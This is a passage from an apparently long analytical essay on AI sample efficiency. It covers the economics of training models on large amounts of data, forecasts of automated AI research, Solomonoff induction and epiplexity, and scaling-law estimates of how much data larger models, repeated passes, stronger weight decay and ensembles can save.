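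A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* disputes how sudden the change would be. Weak and inefficient versions of a new method would probably come first, and developers would run them on the largest computers available and combine them with language models. Chess and Go programs took years to move through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero-style systems would need roughly 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. A new method might therefore give more warning than Byrnes expects, though not necessarily much.

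Another reader asked why anyone should expect a breakthrough within ten years if language models stall, given that neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for so long. One person answered that experiments on the right scale have only recently become affordable. A training run with as much computing as a human brain might perform in a lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. That person thought this argument alone could justify at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

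Dupoux and colleagues suggest tests that would show progress towards such a method before it had any commercial use. Researchers could count how many attempts a system needs to learn an unfamiliar video game, or how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does, and compare the results with people's.

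## The view that the limits need not be overcome

A company can also accept that its models learn inefficiently and sell them anyway. Training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to become a competent programmer would be a poor investment, since a career is short and one person can work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers can handle. Patel regards poor sample efficiency as a serious limit, but he grants in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that laboratories can train models extremely inefficiently and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

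### When wasteful training pays

Let F be the one-off cost of teaching a model a skill, h the cost of a person doing the task once, and a the cost of the model doing it once, including any checking. The training pays for itself after F/(h − a) uses.

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to build spreadsheets that value companies. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to produce training examples of roughly this kind. The other figures here are invented. If 100 bankers each work 1,000 hours, their pay comes to $15 million. Computing and engineering might cost another $15 million, bringing the total training cost, F, to $30 million. A banker who takes two hours to build one spreadsheet costs $300. With the model, computing costs $5 and half an hour of a banker's time to check the result costs $75. Each use therefore saves $220,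 and the training pays for itself after about 136,000 uses. Spread over a million uses, the training cost adds $30 to each, and over a billion it adds three cents.

If a more efficient learner could learn the same task from 100 hours of a banker's time, for $15,000, it would break even after 69 uses. For a task that banks everywhere perform, the difference hardly matters. But if one firm has its own version of the task and performs it 1,000 times a year, the more efficient learner would recover its training cost in less than a month, while the less efficient one would take 136 years.

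If the checker rejects 30% of the spreadsheets and a banker has to redo them, the average saving falls to $130 and the break-even point rises to about 231,000 uses. If more than 73% fail, the average use loses money, so the laboratory can never recover the cost of training. It also has to pay again whenever the task changes. If new accounting rules made the examples obsolete every year, it would need 136,000 uses every year to break even.

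Plenty of work is common enough to pass this test. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel puts the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year. A thousandth of that would pay for about 1,700 skills at $30 million each. In the same conversation, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. This growth shows that customers value what wastefully trained models can do, but it doesn't show that their payments have covered the cost of training.

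A model that learns slowly in training may still learn quickly in use. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) describes the hope that everything an employee learns in the first six months could one day fit into a model's input. The laboratory would then not have to train the model on each firm's habits. But users cannot share the memory that this kind of learning requires. Llama 3-70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its input, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes for a single user. Newer designs need less, but the total still grows with every user and every week of experience.

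Another argument is that focusing research on models' greatest weakness may be a mistake, much as it can be a mistake to plan a career around one's weakest skills. Copying the brain's efficiency might not produce the most useful AI, and nobody can predict what the necessary breakthrough would cost, while known methods are still producing better systems. This is a reasonable argument about strategy, and it fits what the leading laboratories are doing. It is weaker as a forecast, because steady improvement in some abilities doesn't show that models will acquire the others. A company that wants to sell powerful tools can ignore this weakness for longer than one that wants to replace every kind of worker.

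### Data shortages in automated research

The most ambitious plan for AI that learns inefficiently is to have it do AI research. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still learning much less efficiently than they do, meaning that a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The systems would be faster and more numerous, and would have read more. Where they had little data to learn from, Forethought expects them to rely on constant testing and very long reasoning, or to leave the work to people. It guesses that people and AI together might then supply ten times as much research labour as before. If labour and computing each account for half of progress, software would improve about three times as fast (roughly the square root of ten).

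Forethought then considers four ways in which a shortage of data might spoil the plan. One is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job in the economy. The automated researchers are meant to remove this need by inventing an efficient learner. So Forethought thinks inefficient learning is good enough to produce these researchers, but not necessarily for all work.

Another worry is that past progress relied on exponential growth in data, which cannot continue. Forethought replies that it is forecasting software progress, which means getting the same ability from less computing and data. But it concedes that much of the measured gain in efficiency may have come from better data.

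So far, developers have improved their data by drawing on what people already know. They filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations and have models rebuild software that people wrote. None of this makes the data much better than the best human work. To go further, AI would have to construct better examples itself, for instance by reasoning about each one for a long time. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and experts already build practice tasks that they could not solve themselves. But it expects the work to be slower.

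As with the paradigm tax, Forethought argues that an equal handicap at every step would not stop progress from accelerating. The larger the speed-up assumed at the start, the more unequal the handicaps could be before the acceleration disappeared. In Forethought's example, AI without the handicap would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the loss of human data stretched the first step to six months, the second would also have to take six months, six times as long as planned, to end the acceleration. If the second step had been expected to take three months, doubling it would have been enough.

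Forethought also considers the possibility that data gradually becomes harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. Past trends would then already include the slowdown, and progress could speed up once AI passed the ceiling. Forethought thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, but that it would probably be small, because data in many areas is already close to the best human work and progress may not have slowed there.

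The last of the four is the paradigm tax on techniques that no human has written about. The assumption that AI can do research without learning efficiently is hardest to defend here, because research keeps producing things that were not in any training data.

### Work that developers cannot prepare for

A laboratory can spread the cost of teaching a model a skill only if it knows in advance that people will need that skill. Baseten (2026), an AI infrastructure company, contrasts a model that summarizes documents with one that works as an employee. Developers can write tests that cover summarizing, and the model can learn from thousands of documents, but nobody can list in advance everything an employee will have to do.

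How much this matters depends on the job. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough for older technology to automate. But he thinks software engineers deal every day with problems quite unlike a model's training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more productive. Amodei told Patel that he expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% at some point. He stressed that this claim is much stronger than saying models will write 90% of the code, or even do 90% of engineers' current tasks, since engineers may move on to new ones. Amodei gave no date, so both predictions could turn out to be right.

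One response is to collect far more data. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic defended the claim that the algorithms of the time, given enough data, could automate office work. He imagined training a model on recordings of every screen in America, which would make it competent enough to attempt long tasks whose results are easy to judge, such as running a website that makes money. He accepted that progress would be slower in some fields, such as biology, where a model has to wait for cells to grow.

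Patel answers that, besides an easily judged result, the model needs to be able to attempt the task thousands of times from the same starting point. A laboratory can give a thousand copies of a model the same program with a missing feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies trying the same checkout page. He thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and applications than to program, although it is usually obvious whether an order went through. Developers can build imitations of the websites, and he expects models to do much of that work before long. But nobody can build a faithful copy of an election, a court case or a new company's market. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to find out what made the difference.

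Reading about such work may not help much either. Reed compares it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it, and he argues that some of the missing information doesn't exist until someone acts. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so even a perfect simulator could not supply their choices in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed similarly argue that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulator, so a learner has to keep correcting its approximations as it works.

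Companies may refuse to give a laboratory private records that would help their competitors. Forethought suggests that a laboratory could train a model on one firm's data for that firm's exclusive use. That might protect the firm's advantage, but the firm would have to pay for all of the training. In the spreadsheet example, only the efficient learner was worth training for one firm.

The argument from shared cost is therefore strong for tasks that many customers need, that change slowly and that a model can practise repeatedly with a clear result. These include fixing bugs that a test can detect and many routine tasks in accounting and analysis. The argument does not settle whether models can learn the parts of a job that are specific to one employer, or work such as running a campaign or building a business, where each attempt is slow and changes the situation. Most professional jobs include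 both kinds of work. Practice on the first kind might make models good at the second, and Amodei told Patel he was almost certain that it would. He admitted some doubt about tasks without a checkable answer, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel.

### Is AI research common work?

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again, or they rerun an old experiment with different settings. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. He doubts that AI can invent such ideas yet, but expects that systems without much creativity could still improve themselves, though more slowly.

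Clark's evidence is good for engineering. On an Anthropic test that asks a model to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Another test asks AI agents to train small language models further to raise their scores on various exams. As of April 2026, the best agents reached 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers produced. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but that it is unclear how much of research remains beyond that.

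Both tests return a score after each attempt, and the experiments are small enough to repeat. But in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed argues that other parts of the work, such as picking promising questions, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, take real experience. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, laboratories would need months of recordings to begin with, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He also thinks an automated researcher would be worst at finding new paradigms.

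Forethought expects laboratories to train their systems on whatever those systems do badly, since laboratories can observe their own research in full. This should work for weaknesses that show up often and quickly. It is less convincing for judgement about which ideas will still work in a very large training run, since a laboratory can do only a few such runs, not the thousands that practice would require. One reader of Forethought's essay also objected that researchers must keep updating their judgement as the field changes, which may itself require learning from few examples. If so, a system that needs many examples to learn could speed up the engineering a great deal and still depend on people to choose the direction of research, at least until someone made it learn more efficiently.

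## What the best possible learner would be

People show that a learner can manage with less text than today's models use, but not how little would be enough. A stricter standard is the lowest loss that any learner could reach from the same data. Mathematicians have defined a learner that meets this standard, but the definition requires an assumption about the world and ignores how much computation the learner would need.

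### Optimal for a given prior

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and a learner's prior, its belief before the first toss, gives each possibility a 50% chance. After three heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of three heads under that hypothesis, which is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. The two-headed coin is now eight times as likely as the fair one, so its probability is 8/9. To predict the next toss, the learner averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, and gets about 94% for heads. A learner that predicts this way is Bayes-optimal. If the coin came from a bag in which half the coins had two heads and the rest were fair, no other method would have a lower loss on average.

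A learner that expected only one coin in a thousand to have two heads would put the chance of another head at 50.4% after the same three tosses. It is also Bayes-optimal, but for a different prior. The tosses barely change its prediction, though they change the other learner's a great deal. Which learner is more sample-efficient depends on the proportion of two-headed coins in the bag.

A perfectly neutral prior does not solve this problem. If a learner considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely, it cannot use past flips to predict the next one, because half of the possible continuations always begin with heads and half with tails. Averaged over all sequences, every method of prediction is right half the time. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no single algorithm can do well on all problems without strong assumptions.

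*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that no free lunch theorems may not restrict machine learning much in practice, because real problems share a lot of structure and neural networks favour that kind of structure. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length have a description even ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Ordinary text compresses far more than that, so a learner that favours simple explanations has an advantage on it, but no theorem guarantees that the same holds for other data.

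For artificial tasks with a known prior, researchers can calculate the Bayes-optimal predictions and compare a trained model's predictions with them, but nobody knows the right prior for human writing.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a prior that covers everything a computer program could generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes it as combining Epicurus's principle of keeping every theory that fits the observations with William of Occam's principle of preferring the simplest.

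Imagine a general-purpose computer that takes random coin tosses as its program. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, and any particular 30-bit program with a probability of 1 in 2³⁰. The prior probability of some data x is the chance that such a random program prints x and then anything at all. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the formula, in which |p| is the length of program p in bits:

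P(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, the learner adds up the weights of the programs that continue with a 1 and compares the total with that of the programs that continue with a 0. After 01010101, for example, one program that fits prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 four times and then only ones. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first program's weight, so the learner strongly expects a 0.

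Nobody can predict text with certainty, so the best program for text is one that gives the correct probability of each next token. The same prior covers this case, because it amounts to a weighted mixture of all the predictors that programs can express, as *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities. That program has a weight of about 2^(−K) in the mixture, so the mixture gives any text at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. In bits, loss is the negative base-two logarithm of probability. It follows, with a small constant left out, that

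total loss of the mixture − total loss of the true predictor ≤ K

on average, however long the text is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives its bounds from the same inequality. The two coin learners show it on a small scale. If the coin has two heads, the learner that gave this a 50% chance can never lose more than one bit in total through not knowing, while the learner that gave it one chance in a thousand can lose about ten.

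For data with no randomness, the guarantee also limits the number of mistakes the learner makes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the limit as about 1.4 times the length, in bits, of any program that generates the data. If a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence, the learner would make at most about 1,400 mistakes on it.

Nobody can build this learner, because it would have to determine which programs eventually print the data. No general procedure can do that, since some programs run forever. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but there is no way to know how close they are.

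K is also impossible to compute in general. Writing a program that outputs some data proves that the data's shortest description is no longer than that program. But a theorem by Gregory Chaitin shows that, above a certain limit, nobody can prove that the shortest description is longer than a given length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts that limit at no more than a few thousand bits on typical theoretical computers. So someone might one day prove that language models are wasteful by finding a short description of the regularities in text, but nobody could prove that no such description exists.

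The definition also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Over an endless sequence this makes no difference, but over a finite library it can, because someone could design a language in which every useful program is a terabyte long. Solomonoff's learner therefore still has a prior, set by the choice of language. It also assumes that a program could calculate the true probabilities.

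### Fixed data, fixed computing and fixed size

How close a model is to the best possible at its scale can depend on whether its training data, its computing or its number of parameters is held fixed. The table applies the scaling law, with the corrected constants, to DeepMind's Chinchilla.

| Held fixed | Free to vary | Lowest predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data: 1.4 trillion tokens | Model size and computing | 1.89 |
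| Computing: 6 × 10²³ operations | Balance of model size and data | 1.97 |
| Size: 70 billion parameters | Data and computing | 1.90 |

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, which by this formula is about as low as its training budget allows. A much larger model would have learned more from the same tokens, and more text would have improved Chinchilla even at its current size.

These figures describe one training recipe, and a different learner could do better in every row. With fixed data and unlimited computing, the ideal is the Bayes-optimal learner, and nobody knows how far below 1.89 it would get. With a fixed model size, the ideal is the best possible setting of the 70 billion parameters, which ordinary training might never find.

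Critics of models' sample efficiency have fixed data in mind, whereas compute-optimal training aims only at the best result for fixed computing.

### What a limited learner cannot extract

Data can contain enough information to determine an answer that is still too hard to find. In a problem called sparse parity, each example is a row of, say, 100 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in five secret positions is odd or even. The learner has to find those positions. There are about 75 million possible sets of five. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain, so 35 examples nearly always leave only the right one.

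A computer could check 75 million sets quickly. With 1,000 bits and ten secret positions, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. About 90 examples would still be enough to identify the right one, but checking every set would be infeasible.

This problem is hard for neural networks because they learn by gradual improvement. A guess with four of the five positions right predicts the labels no better than a guess with none right, so the network gets almost no sign that it is close. Any method that relies on noisy averages over many examples, known as statistical queries, has the same difficulty, and the number of steps it needs rises steeply with the number of secret positions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that several kinds of network learn sparse parities in nearly as few steps as this limit allows. Most of that work used fresh examples at every step, so the networks also needed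 far more data than the problem requires. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that extra network width and extra examples can each make up for a shortage of the other.

A program designed for parities needs neither. It can treat each label as an equation and solve for the secret positions, which takes only slightly more than 100 examples for rows of 100 bits. But it has to store roughly 100 equations with 100 terms each. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner needs exponentially many examples to learn parities in general if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits.

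Finzi and colleagues propose a general measure of what a learner with limited computing can get from data. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a given time limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. They call this program's length the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with that much computing can extract. The number of bits needed to encode the data is its time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to such a learner.

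In an extreme example, encryption software can stretch a secret 256-bit number into a million bits that look random. A learner with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ secret numbers and, after seeing a little more than 256 bits, predict the rest perfectly. For any learner with a practical time limit, all million bits are noise and the epiplexity is close to zero. The proof assumes that such secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

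Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They soon reached their lowest loss with rule 15, made no progress with rule 30, and kept improving slowly with rule 54. All three rules are equally short, so a learner with unlimited computing power would have found them about equally easy. A slowly falling loss can therefore come from a very simple source that takes a lot of computation to simulate.

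In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing appeared to learn more and more approximate rules about patterns that move and collide. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the estimated length of its description fell abruptly, probably because it had found the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon for natural data at realistic budgets, where more computing should usually reveal more structure rather than a shorter explanation.

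Their measurements are approximate. They can search only among neural networks, not all programs, and the easier of their two methods usually gives results several times larger than the more rigorous one. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, and text scored higher in epiplexity than chess games or images. Epiplexity measures how much structure the data has, but not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

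### Excess loss over a trillion tokens

Solomonoff's bound limits total excess loss, and the scaling law makes it possible to estimate that total for a language model. With the constants published in 2022, the data term after u tokens is 410.7/u^0.28. Adding this up over every token from the first to the Dth gives approximately

total excess loss = 410.7 × D^0.72 / 0.72

For a trillion tokens, D^0.72 is about 4.4 × 10⁸, and the total is about 2.5 × 10¹¹ nats, the natural-logarithm units used in the scaling law. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 45 gigabytes. The corrected constants give 24 gigabytes.

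The total is the extra space needed to compress the text with the model's predictions, updating the model after each token, instead of with the true probabilities. The true probabilities would give a file of about 305 gigabytes, and the model's predictions would add 45 gigabytes. By the simpler of Finzi and colleagues' methods, about 13 of those 45 gigabytes represent what the model has learned. The other 32 reflect the excess loss that remains at the end of training, counted over all trillion tokens.

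The ideal learner's excess would be at most K. If someone could describe the regularities of text in one gigabyte, at least 44 of the 45 gigabytes would be waste. If the shortest description took more than 45 gigabytes, the bound would give no evidence of waste, but the ideal learner might still do better than the model, because K is only an upper limit. Grammar might fit into a small program, but the probabilities of text also depend on names, dates, places and an enormous number of other facts, and nobody knows how far all of this can be compressed.

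The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The model reads each token only once.
- The model has unlimited size, so the size term is zero. A real model would have a larger excess.
- E, the floor in the scaling law, equals the true entropy of text, meaning the loss of a perfect predictor. If the true entropy were lower by only 0.1, the excess would be 18 gigabytes larger.

It also goes beyond the original experiments, which used at most 500 billion tokens. The loss at each point is for a training run that ended there, and a longer run measured partway would have a somewhat higher loss.

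### Why learning curves follow power laws

If text has a description of finite length, the ideal learner's total excess loss is finite. But if excess loss follows a power law with an exponent below 1, as in the scaling law, its total grows without limit. The ideal learner's excess loss would therefore eventually have to fall faster than the scaling law predicts, though perhaps only after far more text than anyone has.

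A power law can still be the best achievable result if there are infinitely many things to learn. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied a toy world with infinitely many facts, some common and most rare. The probability that the ith most common fact comes up is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), where a is a positive number. This is a Zipf distribution, and word frequencies follow a similar pattern. The learner memorizes each fact it meets and makes an error whenever a new one comes up.

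After n examples, the learner has probably met the facts whose probability is above 1/n, but few of the rarer ones. The boundary lies at about fact number n^(1/(1+a)). The facts beyond it have a combined probability proportional to that number raised to the power −a, so

error ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

If a is about 0.39, the exponent is 0.28, the same as in the 2022 scaling law. If the facts are unrelated, no learner could predict one it hasn't seen, so memorizing is the best possible method and the power law is not a sign of waste. A learner could improve only by choosing its examples. If it could request each fact once, from most to least frequent, its error would fall as n^(−a), with an exponent of 0.39 instead of 0.28.

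In a finite world, the error eventually stops following a power law. When Hutter applied the model to the words of a real book, the error roughly followed a power law at first, but eventually fell much faster because there were few new words left to learn.

Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believes it captures a true reason for the observed curves. Its main weakness as a model of text is that it treats related facts as separate. Someone who knows how French verbs work can guess the forms of a verb they have never seen, whereas Hutter's learner has to see each form separately. The larger the share of text that follows from general rules, the more a learner could improve on Hutter's.

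*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on such relations within text. The next word often depends on much earlier words, but the link weakens with distance, and a model needs more text to tell a weak link from chance. More data therefore lets the model use a longer stretch of preceding text. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the strongest links between tokens are about 7.6 times weaker at ten times the distance. Detecting these weaker links takes about 58 times as much text, because random noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The model can then use ten times as much context, which cuts its excess loss to about 47% of what it was. This reduction from 58 times the data corresponds to an exponent of 0.185.

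The same calculation gives an exponent of 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed with the learning curves of small models, though Cagnetta and colleagues had calculated the exponents from separate measurements of the text, without fitting them to those curves. This agreement is stronger evidence than a match from a toy model that can be adjusted to fit any curve. But the experiments tested only links across a few tens of tokens, while leading models take in hundreds of thousands.

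Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that their result may reflect a fundamental limit on language models. But their explanation assumes a learner that quickly makes good use of all the context within its reach and finds new links by noticing which tokens occur together. A learner with a better prior might infer a link between distant tokens from what it already knew, before the pair had appeared often enough to be noticed.

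The shape of a learning curve isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce similar power laws: rare situations (as in Hutter's model), differences between learners, and a mixture of errors that shrink at different speeds. Cagnetta and colleagues mention experiments that produced power laws from data with no obvious power-law structure, such as random walks on networks.

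Changing the learner while keeping the data the same is more informative, because a better learning curve shows that the data did not set the limit on the old one. Cagnetta and colleagues cite an example from simple artificial languages with a hierarchy of hidden rules. Convolutional networks, which are designed to assume that a pattern works the same way wherever it appears, can learn these languages from less data than transformers need.

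## How much data larger models and more computing can save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel calculates that unlimited parameters would cut the data models need only about tenfold. The calculation relies on the scaling law for standard training, in which models read each token once. Experiments since 2025 have measured how much data other training methods save by using more computing on the same text.

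### Deriving the tenfold figure

In a compute-optimal model, α times the size term of the scaling law equals β times the data term. If the data term is d, the size term is (β/α)d, and the loss exceeds its floor by d(1 + β/α).

A model with unlimited parameters has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term of d(1 + β/α). The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of data it needs falls by a factor of

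(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants published in 2022 give an 8.5-fold saving. The corrected constants give 7.1-fold, as do the equal exponents of 0.353 from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023). Patel's figure is therefore slightly high, but he is right that different constants would not change the conclusion. The formula does not include the amount of data, so by this law the saving is the same for compute-optimal models of every size.

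Most of it comes from the first increases in size. The table uses the corrected constants and starts from a compute-optimal model.

| Model size | Data needed for the same loss | Computing needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 100% | 1 |
| 2 times larger | 57% | 1.15 times as much |
| 10 times larger | 29% | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 19% | 19 times as much |
| 1,000 times larger | 16% | 160 times as much |
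| Unlimited | 14% | Unlimited |

Patel roughly estimates that the brain is 20 times the size of large AI models. A compute-optimal model made 20 times larger would still need about a quarter of the data, but he estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models.

### Over-trained models have more to gain

The saving is larger for an over-trained model. The smallest of Meta's first Llama 3 models has roughly 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, those figures give a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084. Without the size term, the data term could rise to 0.259, about three times its value, with the same loss, and that takes 55 times less data. The corrected constants give terms of 0.173 and 0.032 and a saving of about 166-fold.

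Much of this saving comes only from reversing the decision to over-train. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model of 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss from about 645 billion tokens, 23 times less data. It would take less than a fifth of the computing to train, but four times as much to run. Removing the size limit then reduces the data needed by the usual further factor of seven. The figures of 55 and 166 are very uncertain, because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times more than the longest training run used to fit either set of constants.

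The larger figures probably don't apply to the models Patel has in mind. He assumes about 5 trillion parameters and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. With 100 trillion tokens, the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, which is about compute-optimal.

### Where the formula stops applying

The scaling law summarizes past training runs and may not hold for very large models trained on little data. Its two terms are independent, so with a fixed amount of text it predicts that every increase in size lowers the loss. But Kim and colleagues found that under the standard training recipe, which the law describes, loss eventually rises as models grow. They point out that Kaplan and colleagues had seen the same thing in single-pass training. A very large model has enough spare capacity to overfit, which means memorizing details of its training text that don't help it predict anything else.

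The tenfold figure may be too pessimistic for other training recipes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fixes only the amount of text and leaves computing unlimited. A developer can then vary the number of passes over the text, the size of the model and the strength of regularization, and the relevant limit is the lowest loss any combination reaches. The tenfold figure covers only one of these choices. Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether" is reasonable if the alternative is a larger model trained in the usual way, but a different recipe might also have a different curve.

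### Repeating the text

The simplest use of extra computing is to go through the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on repeated text and fitted a formula for what each pass is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the repeated text is worth about as much as

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

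fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, nearly as much as four times the data. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times the text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

The formula's value never falls as data is repeated, so it cannot account for harm from repetition. But Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes over the data, the loss on new text starts to rise while the loss on the training text keeps falling. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged this and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with repetition to the scaling law. With this penalty, another pass eventually does harm, and the computing is better used on a larger model.

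When good text runs short, repeating it can also work better than adding lower-quality text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training on filtered text for several passes, with suitable regularization, beat training on the ten-times-larger collection it was filtered from.

### Stronger regularization

For their baseline, Kim and colleagues already trained on the same 200 million tokens repeatedly, tuning the number of passes for each model size. The best models were trained for four or eight passes. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

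The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. If a parameter helps the model predict many different passages, training on them keeps restoring it, but a parameter that only helps the model recite one passage fades before that passage is repeated. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, more than 30 times the usual setting, for the larger ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* also finds that a value of 1.0 cuts its measure of overfitting by about 70%.

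Developers could easily have missed this in short trials. With strong weight decay, the loss falls more slowly for most of the run and drops below the loss with the usual setting only near the end. Developers also had little reason to look for this effect, because a model that sees each token once has less chance to memorize that token.

With regularization tuned, larger models were reliably better. The loss followed

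0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is about three times the one Hoffmann and colleagues found for size, so the benefit of more parameters arrives quickly and then runs out. By this formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of the limit for unlimited size. Kim and colleagues later trained a model with 3.2 billion parameters, and its loss was within 0.008 of the prediction. That is good evidence that, for this recipe and this much text, unlimited size would add very little.

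Batch size also affects the loss. A batch is the text a model processes between updates, so smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data. Laboratories usually prefer large batches because many chips can share the work. Kim and colleagues found that smaller batches gave a lower loss, so they used 64 sequences per batch, the smallest number practical on their hardware. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that, with repeated text, smaller batches can give a lower loss even when training has to finish by a fixed deadline.

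### Averaging many models

Training normally produces a single model, whereas a Bayes-optimal learner averages over many hypotheses. An ensemble is a crude step towards that average. Developers train several models that differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text, then average their predictions.

Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of unlimited size, built from 300-million-parameter models, would reach a loss of 3.34. Three such models were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The ensemble's estimated limit fell to 3.27 when each model made twice as many passes over the training data with half the weight decay. Each model then overfitted slightly and performed worse alone, but the ensemble improved.

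Kim and colleagues cite one theory that a text often contains several clues to the same answer. Under this theory, a single network tends to learn one clue and ignore the rest, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. If so, extra networks have to learn independently to help. When the team trained ten networks jointly as a single system, the loss was only 0.02 lower than for one network. They also tried a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It was hardly better than an ordinary model that used the same number per token, so adding parameters in this way, with little extra computation, may not save much data.

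Increasing both the number of models in the ensemble and their size gives the estimated limit of 3.17 and the 5.17-fold saving. The measured 3.75-fold saving came from an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model made 16 passes over the data, training all five took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 50 times as many as training the best baseline model. Every answer also requires running all five models.

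The multiplier stayed above five at all four amounts of text Kim and colleagues tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. They advise treating the estimated limits as rough because some of them, unlike the measured saving, come from curves fitted to the end points of other fitted curves.

The absolute results were still modest. By Patel's estimate, 200 million tokens is about as much language as a person hears and reads by adulthood. The five-model ensemble answered 50% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 42% for the best model trained in the standard way. (BabyLM, a contest that compares models with children, sets similar limits on text.)

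### Returning to one model

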